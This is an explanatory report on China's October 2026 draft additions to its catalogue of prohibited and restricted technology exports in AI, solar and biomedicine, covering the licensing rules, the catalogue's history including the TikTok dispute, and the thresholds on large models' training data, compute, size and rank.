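# China's October 2026 draft export controls on AI, biomedicine and solar technologies

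## The announcement of 16 October 2026 and the law it rests on

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue) lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a government licence. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain the Catalogue and have revised it several times since 2001. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, they proposed adding 40 technologies. More than half concern artificial intelligence, and the rest concern solar manufacturing and biomedicine.

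The Catalogue covers know-how such as designs, production processes, patents and trained AI models. A company exports technology when it transfers this know-how from China to a recipient outside the country, for example by selling it, licensing it or coming under foreign control.

### Forty technologies

The announcement, published by 商务部 (2026) (MOFCOM's name in Chinese), covers 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of these 40, the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to MOFCOM's spokesperson in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The examples below come from the spokesperson's answers and from Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

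| Field | Entries | Prohibited, for example | Restricted, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 23 | Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Using AI to find software vulnerabilities; AI chip design |
| Solar power | 12 | Producing perovskite and tandem modules, two newer types of solar panel | Polysilicon engineering for production lines of 30,000 tonnes a year or more |
| Biomedicine | 5 | Genetically modifying disease-causing microbes | Finding and validating new drug targets for cell and gene therapy |

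The AI entries fall into four groups: large models (the systems behind chatbots), agents (which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps), computing clusters (many AI chips working as one machine), and information processing.

Neither the main text of the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers divide the 23 AI entries into prohibited and restricted, but the entries in the other two fields limit how many can be prohibited. In biomedicine, Yicai Global's description amounts to three prohibitions (work on pathogens, process platforms for cell and gene therapy, and process platforms for drugs made of short strands of RNA) and two restrictions. At least one solar entry is also prohibited. Together these account for at least four of the 14 prohibitions, so the draft can prohibit at most ten AI technologies and must restrict at least 13.

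The draft's AI prohibitions include malicious code. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, identifies two more: large models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. 荣 lists chips and computing clusters only as restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists voiceprint recognition and three-dimensional flash memory design as restricted.

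MOFCOM expects the vast majority of AI technologies to remain free to export. Most of the new entries have technical thresholds, and anything below a threshold stays outside the Catalogue. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), Ren Qing, a partner at the Beijing firm Global Law Office, similarly described the additions as limited to core, foundational and advanced technologies. The freedom to export most other technologies is little help to a company whose whole business is one advanced model.

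### A proposal, and a duty already in force

Announcement No. 48 does two things at once, and press accounts sometimes run them together.

The first is a consultation, in which anyone could write to MOFCOM by email, fax or post until 15 November 2026 about the scope of the new entries, their technical thresholds, the planned controls and the easier treatment offered in some cases. The 40 entries become law only when the ministries publish a revised Catalogue and it takes effect.

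The second is a temporary duty to register, which applies from the day of the announcement until the revised Catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must record the transaction in MOFCOM's online system. The duty also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October.

A Chinese firm that agreed in late October 2026 to license a listed solar process to a factory abroad, for example, had to register the deal first. The draft did not require the firm to get a licence, though it needed one if an entry already in the Catalogue covered the process. The same applies for now to technologies on the proposed prohibited list, since the announcement requires registration and sets out no approval step. MOFCOM therefore learns who is exporting what, and to whom, before it settles the final rules. The spokesperson gave this as one purpose of the measure, along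 with guarding against risky exports in the meantime.

### Technology and product

The Catalogue generally does not cover products made with a listed technology, so a manufacturer can keep exporting solar panels even if the process used to make them is listed. The main exception is also in solar power, where the draft covers key and core equipment that embodies a listed technology. Exporting such equipment can transfer the process along with the hardware.

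With AI the line between technology and product is harder to see, and it helps to know what a model consists of.

A large model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, images, computer code or other data. It contains parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good, and the resulting values are the model's weights. The two terms are nearly interchangeable in ordinary use, but "parameters" is more common when people discuss size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters by 荣's figures. The weights can be stored in computer files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help.

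Most customers never receive the weights. They use the model through a website, an app or an API, an interface that lets the customer's own software send requests to the model and get answers back. The weights stay on the provider's computers in China when the answers are sent abroad.

A company can sell a model's output worldwide without handing over the model. In the answers that 新华网 published, MOFCOM's core test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. By that test, API access to a restricted model is not an export of the model's technology, but installing the model on a foreign customer's computers is.

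### From the Foreign Trade Law to a licence

The parent statute is the Foreign Trade Law. Under Article 20, MOFCOM works with other departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, to draw up, adjust and publish the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The State Council set out the working rules in 2001 in the Regulations on the Administration of Import and Export of Technologies. The Regulations define technology export broadly, as any transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including assigning or licensing a patent, passing on a trade secret and providing technical services.

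Together these rules sort technologies into three classes.

- **Prohibited.** Companies may not export the technology.
- **Restricted.** Companies may export it with a licence.
- **Free.** Companies may export it without a licence. The Regulations require them to register the contract, but the contract is valid whether or not they have done so.

MOFCOM restated the rules for the first two classes when it last revised the Catalogue, as reported in China Daily's *New catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export published* (2025). The restricted part is much longer than the prohibited part. The Regulations set out how officials review an application. A translator's note in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Catalogue does not explain this procedure.

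For biomedical process platforms, "prohibited" would apply only to transfers of ownership, Yicai Global reports. A Chinese company could still license its platform to a foreign partner, because the draft does not cover such licensing.

For a restricted technology, the Regulations (as amended in 2020) lay down a procedure in two rounds:

1. The exporter applies before it has a deal. The commerce authorities review the application together with the science and technology authorities, and have 30 working days to approve or refuse it. Where the technology also needs a secrecy review, separate rules apply.
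2. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent for a technology export licence. Only then may it hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party and sign a contract.
3. The exporter submits the signed contract, along with the letter of intent and a list of the technical materials it will hand over. Officials check that the contract is genuine and have 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence.
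4. The contract takes effect on the day the authorities issue the licence.

The official time limits add up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks. The process takes longer in practice because the parties have to negotiate between the two rounds.

For many companies the order of the steps will matter more than the number of days. A start-up that wants to license a restricted model to a foreign buyer has to apply to the government before it can negotiate seriously over price and terms, and the buyer has to wait without knowing whether the sale will be allowed. Doing without the export licence is hardly practical. The spokesperson noted that exporters of solar technology need it to deal with banks, the tax office, customs and the foreign exchange authorities.

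### What an automatic licence saves

The ministries propose automatic licences as a shortcut for cases they consider low-risk. In China's trade in goods, MOFCOM already uses automatic licences to track certain shipments, and must grant one to anyone who applies properly.

For AI, the proposed cases include releasing a technology as open source, running a company's own data centre abroad, having chips manufactured abroad, doing joint research with foreign resources and taking part in international standard-setting. MOFCOM says exporters in these cases can basically "file and export".

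Compared with the ordinary procedure, the exporter would save most of the nine weeks and, more importantly, avoid the risk of a refusal on policy grounds. The bar on negotiating before the first approval would presumably not apply either, although neither the announcement's main text nor the spokesperson's answers state this explicitly. They also set no deadline in days for automatic licences. Their wording, automatic licensing "and other" facilitation, leaves the ministries some room when they write the final rules.

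Technology that qualifies for an automatic licence stays on the restricted list, and the exporter still has to file. The ministries also propose an exemption, which requires no application, for AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. A developer that released its weights openly last year would therefore be exempt for those weights, while a developer about to release a restricted model for the first time would go through the automatic procedure.

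### The separate list for dual-use items

English-language reports, including Yicai Global's, generally call the draft "export controls". In Chinese law, however, that term usually refers to a different system, based on the Export Control Law of 2020. That law covers military products, nuclear items and dual-use items (goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses).

*AI 企业出海（三）*, by 刘, 蒋 and colleagues at a law firm (2026), describes the two systems as parallel and only partly overlapping. One consists of the Foreign Trade Law, the Regulations and the Catalogue, and the other of the Export Control Law and its supporting rules. MOFCOM runs licensing under both.

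For example, exporters have needed a dual-use licence to ship gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, since August 2023. The technique for producing it falls under the Catalogue, where the ministries updated the relevant entries in July 2025. A company selling both the metal and the technique to a foreign customer would have to deal with both systems.

Checking the Catalogue is therefore not enough for AI companies. A technology missing from the 40 new entries may still need a dual-use licence, and an exporter with an automatic licence under the Catalogue may still have to meet separate requirements under the Export Control Law. The stated grounds for the two systems have also become more similar. MOFCOM defends the AI entries largely by citing attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems, as one would expect for a dual-use list.

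### How the ministries prepared the draft

Work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster. Some of it had leaked by the summer. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM had consulted leading AI and semiconductor companies, as summarised in Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. Officials had asked the AI companies, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai), about limiting the transfer of key training data abroad and whether foreign users should be allowed to download the weights of the most advanced Chinese models.

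The October draft is milder on that last point. It contains no general ban on foreign downloads, and it offers automatic licences for open-source releases. The public record does not show whether the companies talked the ministries out of a stricter rule or the ministries had only asked them about one.

Some evidence suggests that the consultation changed the text. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, told 玉渊谭天 that the control criteria for some AI entries had changed since the first version a few months earlier, to keep up with the industry. They also said that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. MOFCOM's spokesperson likewise described extensive consultation with research institutes, industry associations and major firms. These accounts come from people who were involved, and the lawyers' comments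 were published by a state-linked outlet, so they are better evidence that companies were consulted than that companies were satisfied. According to the same account, companies now want to know whether the ministries will issue clearer instructions on applying the rules.

The comment period closed on 15 November 2026. The announcement gives no date for a final version, and the ministries may still change thresholds, move entries between categories or drop them. The previous revision took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to the final text in July, and the one before that took almost a year. Until a revised Catalogue takes effect, the 40 entries remain proposals and exporters of the listed technologies must keep registering.

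## What the export catalogue covered before, including AI

The Catalogue already restricts some AI. Since 2020, Chinese companies have needed a licence to export the technology behind personalised content feeds, and that rule played a part in the long dispute over TikTok's American business. The Catalogue covers single AI functions, such as speech synthesis, and mostly only for Chinese and China's minority languages. It does not yet have an entry for AI models as such.

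### How to read an entry

The current version dates from July 2025 and has 132 entries, of which 23 are prohibited and 109 restricted. Each has a number, a technology name and one or more "control points". CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) is an English translation of the full text. The most important entry for AI is number 086501X, "Information processing technology", which has 18 control points. The fifteenth is "Specialized speech synthesis technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages".

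The number has four parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 08 | The year in which the ministries announced the entry, here 2008 |
| 65 | The industry, here software and information technology services |
| 01 | The entry's place within that industry |
| X | Restricted (*xianzhi* in Chinese); prohibited entries end in J, for *jinzhi* |

The control points define what the ministries control, and they are often much narrower than the technology name. For example, "information processing technology" could describe most software, but a company that licenses its accounting software abroad does not need a licence under this entry, because none of the 18 control points covers accounting.

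Some control points set numerical thresholds. Entry 252604X restricts the technology for making lithium iron phosphate, a battery material, only if the resulting powder has a density of at least 2.58 grams per cubic centimetre under a set pressure, stores at least 160 milliampere-hours per gram, and gives back at least 97% of its charge in the first cycle.

The year code dates the entry as a whole, but the ministries can later add control points without changing the entry's number. For example, they added personalised recommendation, the last point in 086501X, in 2020, but it appears under a 2008 number.

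### Revisions since 2001

The two ministries first issued the Catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020 and 2023, according to the MOFCOM statement translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). They revised it again in July 2025. Of the 132 current entries, 105 have a 2008 number and none has a 2001 number, so in 2008 the ministries evidently renumbered any entries they kept from the first list.

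Many of the older entries protect traditional crafts, native species or military secrets. The prohibited part includes the production of Xuan paper (used for calligraphy), the encryption of China's BeiDou satellite navigation system, and the acupuncture points used for anaesthesia in skull surgery. The restricted part includes methods of breeding giant pandas.

The three latest revisions moved the Catalogue towards advanced industry. The numbers of entries below are MOFCOM's.

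| Revision | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 23 restricted entries, including drones, 3D printing and cryptography; new AI control points in entry 086501X | 9 entries |
| December 2023 | 4 entries, including lidar (laser-based distance sensing) and the editing of human germ cells; a wider ban on rare-earth technology, to include making some magnets | 34 entries |
| July 2025 | 1 entry, on battery cathode materials; new control points on lithium extraction | 3 entries, all on building technology |

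The Catalogue shrank from 164 entries after the 2020 revision to 132 in 2025. Some of the removals were minor. Traditional Chinese building technology, for example, was one of the 24 prohibited entries in the December 2023 version, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates. The ministries dropped it in 2025, saying they wanted to share China's achievements in architecture.

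MOFCOM's spokesperson called the 2026 revision routine and noted that past revisions had both added and removed items, 新华网 reported. But the draft is large by past standards, and Announcement No. 48 mentions only additions. The size comparison is rough because MOFCOM does not always count changes in the same unit. In 2025, it counted five new control points on lithium and a rewritten one on gallium as a single modification.

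The reasons for listing a technology have also shifted. MOFCOM justified the battery controls by citing the technology's growing use in sensitive sectors. CSET read them as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies. The two explanations are compatible, but the second better explains why the thresholds cover only high-performing battery materials.

### The AI entries in force before the draft

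Seven of the 18 control points in entry 086501X clearly concern AI:

- translation from Chinese into foreign languages, if the system scores above 4.5 out of 5 on what is probably a Chinese industry standard (point 6)
- processing of minority languages (point 7)
- speech recognition specialised for Chinese and minority languages (point 8)
- speech synthesis specialised for the same languages (point 15)
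- AI interactive interfaces specialised for the same languages (point 16)
- automatic exam grading specialised for the same languages (point 17)
- personalised recommendation based on data analysis (point 18)

The remaining points mostly cover handling Chinese characters on computers, and some are very old. One covers videotex, a pre-web system that showed pages of text on a screen. Another covers handwriting samples and collections of Chinese text for character recognition, so the Catalogue already controlled some data of the kind developers use to train AI.

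A few other entries cover some AI. The drone entry, for instance, includes the algorithms for autonomous navigation and obstacle avoidance. A 2020 entry on "information countermeasure technology" restricts techniques for finding software vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code, whether or not they use AI.

The scope of these points is unclear. A Chinese-language chatbot could be described as an AI interactive interface for Chinese, and the Catalogue does not define that term or explain what makes such an interface "specialized". If point 16 covered every such chatbot, a developer would have needed a licence to give the underlying model to a foreign customer. Chinese companies have published the weights of many Chinese-language models since 2023, which suggests that neither they nor the ministries read the point so broadly.

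### TikTok and the recommendation algorithm

The best-known test of the 2020 revision is TikTok, the video app developed by the Beijing company ByteDance. The app depends on an algorithm that chooses each user's next video by learning from what they have watched, skipped and liked. Point 18 closely describes this kind of system, covering learning a user's preferences, detecting them in real time, modelling the features of content and matching content to preferences.

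On 14 August 2020 US President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later the Chinese ministries published the revised Catalogue with the new point 18. Any sale that included TikTok's algorithm now needed a licence from the Chinese authorities, although the Catalogue did not name ByteDance. ByteDance announced within days that it would comply and applied for a licence in September.

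That sale never went through, partly because of the Catalogue. American courts also blocked Trump's separate ban on the app, and President Joe Biden withdrew the ban in 2021.

When the US government again pressed for a sale, MOFCOM stated in March 2023 that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would require approval under Chinese law. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of the American business or have the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement while the two governments negotiated. When they agreed on a framework in September 2025, Chinese officials said Beijing would review the technology exports and intellectual property licensing involved.

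The deal closed in January 2026. A joint venture led by the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX became responsible for protecting American users' data and the algorithm used in the United States. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture and ownership of the algorithm, which it licensed to the venture for retraining on American users' data.

ByteDance needed Beijing's approval for this licence, as it would have for a sale. Listing the algorithm therefore gave the Chinese government a formal say in an American transaction for more than five years. The listing's influence on the outcome is harder to judge because Beijing had other ways to pressure ByteDance and was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs.

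Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, publicly advised ByteDance in August 2020 to consider pausing the sale talks. In October 2026 he defended the new draft, telling Global Times that some countries impose "direct or indirect forced technology transfer" on China and that updating the Catalogue helps stop them from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technologies.

### What the draft adds in kind

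The older AI control points mostly cover particular tasks, whereas the draft covers whole layers of the industry. The current catalogue has separate points for translation, exam grading and conversation, all of which a single large model can do. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that quotes the draft's annex, lists four restricted entries, 266504X to 266507X, covering the most advanced models, advanced agents, AI chip design and the technology of large computing clusters. The "26" stands for 2026, and the "65" puts all four, including chip design, in the same industry class as the older language tools.

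The draft also applies numerical thresholds to AI models, based on their training compute, size and performance. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restrictions could apply, for example, to models with 2 trillion parameters or more. The Catalogue already contained numerical thresholds, which can quickly go out of date. Three entries still define a supercomputer as a machine that performs at least 97 trillion operations per second. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about ten times as many in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, but the ministries left the figure unchanged in 2025.

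One of the proposed tests is whether a model ranks among the world's top ten when the company exports it, so the threshold would adjust automatically. The closest equivalent in the current Catalogue is a much vaguer entry on tobacco, which restricts certain breeding materials "of an internationally advanced level".

A third change is that the draft classifies some AI by its training data or intended use. Entry 266501J, which would be the first prohibited entry in the software class, contains the proposed ban on large models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data, or "core data", and then offered as a service. A modest model trained on core data could therefore be prohibited even though a far more capable one trained on ordinary data would need only a licence.

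This approach also has partial precedents in the current Catalogue, which prohibits exports of information security technology used by Chinese government bodies, banks, industry or research institutes if the technology involves state secrets. The Catalogue also prohibits exports of breeding techniques for one protected class of livestock breeds and restricts them for another.

The draft adds to the older points without replacing them. For example, a company that wants to license a small Tibetan speech synthesis model to a foreign firm may still need a licence under point 15, even though the model is far below every threshold for large models. The proposed exemption for technology already in the public domain may not apply, because the announcement describes it only in connection with the new AI entries.

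Companies can currently apply for a licence to export techniques for writing malicious code. If the ministries adopt the draft, companies could no longer do so for techniques that use AI to generate and mutate the code.

### How long a draft takes: the battery example

The battery controls are the most recent example of a proposal becoming law. They took 194 days, from the draft of 2 January 2025 to the final revision of 15 July. According to Geopolitechs, the draft proposed adding controls on cathode materials, lithium extraction and gallium extraction, and lifting those on traditional building techniques. The final text included all four changes.

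The previous round took longer, and its draft changed more. In December 2022 the ministries proposed restricting the technology for making solar wafers, the thin silicon slices used to make solar cells, but they left it out of the final text in December 2023. Several solar technologies in the 2026 draft concern the same stage of production.

The final version of the 2026 draft would appear in late April 2027 if it took as long as the battery revision, or in early October 2027 if it took as long as the revision before that. The battery draft was much simpler, since it dealt mainly with one industry and its cathode thresholds were physical properties that a laboratory can measure. The 2026 draft covers three fields, and some of its AI criteria, such as a model's place in world rankings, are harder to determine. A longer wait and more changes to the text are therefore likely, although the ministries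 consulted leading AI companies before publishing the draft.

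## Large models: training data, computing power, size and rank

The draft controls a large model if it meets either of two tests. The data test depends on what the developer trained the model on. A model can meet the capability test through the computation used in training, its number of parameters, or a place among the world's ten best models.

| Training data | Below all three capability thresholds | At or above at least one |
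|---|---|---|
| Includes core data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Includes important data but no core data | Restricted | Restricted |
| Includes neither | Free | Restricted |

The table leaves aside models already in the public domain, which the draft excludes.

### Core data and important data

The draft would ban exports of large models that provide services after training on China's core data, according to extracts in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. 荣 reports that exports would instead require a licence if the models were trained on important data rather than core data. 玉渊谭天 points out that the size of the model makes no difference.

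Both classes come from the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. Article 21 classifies data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it. The law defines core data as data concerning national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods, or major public interests.

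It does not define important data, and leaves ministries and regions to draw up lists. The State Council's Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, give a general definition, under which data is important if its leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Such data may concern a particular field, group or region, or reach a certain precision or scale. A national standard from 2024 treats core data as the most sensitive part of important data.

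China already restricts the data itself at two levels. In 2021 the South China Morning Post reported on draft rules that would require industrial and telecommunications companies to classify their data as ordinary, important or core. Companies would need government approval to share important data with foreign parties, and core data could not leave the country. The 2026 draft extends the same two levels of restriction to models trained on the data.

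The data test has a technical rationale. Large models can memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have repeatedly prompted models to reproduce passages word for word. A foreign customer with the weights could search for such passages indefinitely without the developer noticing. But the test is a crude response, because it applies whether or not the model has memorised anything sensitive.

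### How a developer would know

Developers may train a large model on trillions of tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). The tokens come from websites, books, computer code and purchased datasets, and no one can read them all. Whether a developer can tell that its training set contains protected data depends mostly on the data's source.

Data from a regulated industry is easier to assess, because the company that holds it should already have classified it. For example, China's 2021 rules on car data define important data to include any video from outside a vehicle that shows faces or number plates, traffic flows around military sites, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. A carmaker that trains a large model on footage from its customers' cars can therefore expect to need an export licence before it licenses the model to a foreign manufacturer,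 even if the model is relatively small. A developer that buys data can ask the seller to state the data's class in the contract.

Text collected from the open web is harder to classify because it has no owner who could vouch for all of it. It would help if MOFCOM adopted an existing rule on data exports. Since March 2024, companies sending data abroad have not had to treat it as "important" for the official security assessment unless a ministry or region has notified them or published a list that includes it. Under such a rule, a model developer could check its sources against the notices and lists. The spokesperson's answers do not mention such a rule for models.

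Authorities publish little about what they classify as core data. A commercial developer is most likely to encounter it through a government or state-owned client. Suppose a company adapts its general model for a power grid operator by training a copy on the operator's core data. The company could not export the adapted copy, but the original would be unaffected because it was not trained on that data. If the company then used the grid data to train its next general model, it could not export that model either. Developers that sell to both sensitive clients at home and customers abroad will have good reason to keep the two sets of training data separate.

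The wording leaves other cases open:

- **Quantity.** The extracts give no minimum amount, so on a literal reading a single protected document among billions would count.
- **Distillation.** Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one. If the larger model trained on important data, the smaller one may have absorbed some of it without ever training on the original documents.
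- **Retrieval.** A model that looks up protected documents while answering a question has not trained on them, so it seems to fall outside the data test. Sending the documents abroad would still fall under the data rules.

### The mistaken reading: "core large models"

The proposed export ban applies to models trained on sensitive national data, but some English-language coverage gives the impression that it covers China's best models. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, told Global Times that "core large models are included in the prohibited category" and "important large models" in the restricted one. The same article describes the ban correctly elsewhere.

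In the wording that 华尔街见闻 and 荣 report, adjectives such as "core" describe the training data, and there is no class of "core large models". A company could still apply for a licence to export China's most capable model if the model's training set contained no core data.

The confusion is understandable because the draft also uses "core" in its capability test, which applies to a large model's "core technologies" and is unrelated to core data.

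### The three capability thresholds

By 荣's account, the core technologies of a large model are restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of the kind computers use for decimal numbers)
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability is at a world-leading level, meaning a rank in the top ten

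A model with fewer than 2 trillion parameters could still be restricted because of its rank or training computation. The subheading of *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 财新网, mentions only the parameter limit, so it could mislead readers.

Neither 荣 nor 玉渊谭天 lists the technologies that count as "core". According to MOFCOM's answers, installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as a technology export. Installation requires the weights and the software that runs them, but not the training code or methods. At least the weights must therefore count as core, because otherwise the rule on installation would have nothing to apply to.

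It is less clear whether the controls cover training methods. A Chinese developer might license only its training code to a foreign company, or a technique that keeps a very large training run stable. These are arguably more valuable than the weights, since the buyer could use them to build its own models. A tool for removing duplicate web pages from a training set is less central, although it also affects the model's quality. Without a list, the developer would have to decide which of these needs an export licence.

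The temporary registration duty already requires exporters to judge for themselves whether a technology falls within the draft, the spokesperson said in answers published by 华尔街见闻. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, have both registered since the announcement, according to 玉渊谭天. The outlet does not name the models or the thresholds.

### Working out the computation

A training run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 290 days, assuming the run achieves 40% of the chips' maximum speed, as it might in practice. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training.

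Developers estimate training computation with a simple rule:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to produce the model's output. It then performs about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the model.

"Active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component sends each token to a few of them. The other experts add almost nothing to the computation for that token.

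A dense model with 2 trillion parameters, exactly at the size threshold, requires 6 × 2 trillion, or 12 trillion, operations per training token. It would therefore reach the computation threshold of 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. That is a modest amount of training data by current standards, so a dense model of this size would normally meet both thresholds.

A mixture-of-experts model might also have 2 trillion parameters but activate only 50 billion per token. Training it takes 300 billion operations per token, so it would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

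Two published models from 2024 show how far apart the designs are in practice:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

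DeepSeek's model was larger in total, but its main training run took less than a tenth of the computation.

The size threshold therefore matters more than the computation threshold for the largest Chinese models, most of which use mixtures of experts. Training the model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, or 9% of the computation threshold, but the model would still be restricted because it has 2 trillion parameters in total. It would have to activate about 556 billion parameters to reach 10^26 operations with the same number of tokens.

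The rule covers only the main training run. Developers now also use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. If this doubled the total in the example, the model would still reach only 18% of the threshold. The reported wording leaves unclear whether such later training counts, or whether a developer must include failed runs and the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

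The computation threshold matters more for smaller models that are mostly or entirely dense. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters, half the size limit, would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens.

### Four Chinese models

荣 applies the thresholds to four well-known models. The exact sizes of the first two come from *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The article wrongly attributes one of Anthropic's models to OpenAI, so its figures need some caution, but the sizes it gives for these two models are consistent with 荣's statement that both exceed 2 trillion parameters.

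| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Threshold met | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Size | Open version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3.5 trillion | Size | Open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | More than 2 trillion | Size | Closed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Rank | Open |

ERNIE 5.0 is the clearest case because it is over the size limit and Baidu has not released the weights, so the exclusion for published technology does not apply. If the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, Baidu would need a licence to install the model in a foreign bank's data centre.

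ERNIE 5.0 also shows that the computation threshold may matter little. Baidu has put its size at 2.4 trillion parameters, of which the model activates less than 3%, or fewer than 72 billion, for each token. By the rule above, the main training run would have needed at least 231 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 400 billion fewer parameters than the size limit, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten, without citing a ranking. 荣 thinks the draft will have no real effect on the model because DeepSeek has published its full weights under a permissive licence. The same goes for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. All three developers would have to check any later version they kept closed against the thresholds.

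### Total or active parameters

荣 counts total parameters towards the size threshold. Counting only active parameters would exclude all the largest mixture-of-experts models. It would also make the size threshold nearly redundant, because a model with 2 trillion active parameters meets the computation threshold after training on 8.3 trillion tokens, and developers now train large models on more than that. The final text could remove the doubt by adding the word "total".

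Even a model's total parameter count can vary with what is counted. DeepSeek describes V3 as a model with 671 billion parameters, but the published files contain 685 billion because they include an extra module that predicts several tokens at once. A 2% difference could decide whether a model close to the limit needs a licence. The sources also differ slightly on the limit. 荣 writes "at least" 2 trillion and 玉渊谭天 writes "more than" 2 trillion, which would matter for a model of exactly that size.

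Despite these small problems, size is the easiest of the three thresholds to check. An official with the model's files can count its parameters, but needs the developer's records to find out how much computation was used to train it.

Developers can also easily avoid the size threshold. A developer planning foreign sales could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and lose little in performance. It could also distil a restricted model into one a tenth the size and sell that abroad. The smaller model would have much of the larger one's ability but, measured on its own, might fall below both the size and computation thresholds. It could then meet the capability test only through its rank.

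A fixed limit will cover more models over time. According to 钛媒体, ByteDance was developing a model with several trillion parameters in August 2026. MOFCOM has promised to adjust the Catalogue as technology develops and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but the ministries left the old supercomputer threshold in place in 2025. If they treated the 2-trillion limit the same way, companies would eventually need licences for ordinary models.

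### Whose top ten?

The rank threshold does not become outdated in this way, and it covers efficient models that the other two would miss, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But rank is much harder to apply than a parameter count, and none of the published explanations specifies which ranking to use.

Public rankings use different methods. LMArena, an American site, shows users two anonymous answers and asks them to choose the better one. Other rankings combine scores from fixed tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Chinese organisations run their own, including SuperCLUE, which concentrates on Chinese-language tasks. A model could therefore be seventh on one list and fifteenth on another, and its exporter would prefer the list that places it lower.

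A model's rank also depends on how versions are counted. Rankings often list several versions of the same model, for instance with longer or shorter reasoning. If three American companies held the first nine places with three versions each, only one place in the top ten would remain for everyone else. If the ranking counted only each company's best model, seven places would remain, and several more Chinese models could need a licence even though none had improved.

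It is also unclear whether "capability" means general ability or ability in a particular field. Kling, the video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, competes with other video models and does not appear in chatbot rankings. If the ministries applied the top-ten test to each field separately, they would restrict many more Chinese models, including some far below the other two thresholds.

Ranks change quickly. 荣 notes that four American companies have released new models in close succession since the start of autumn. Each strong release can push a Chinese model down the list. Neither 荣 nor 玉渊谭天 says when the rank is determined. If the ministries went by the rank at the time of export, a Chinese model could become free to export because an American competitor had released a stronger one.

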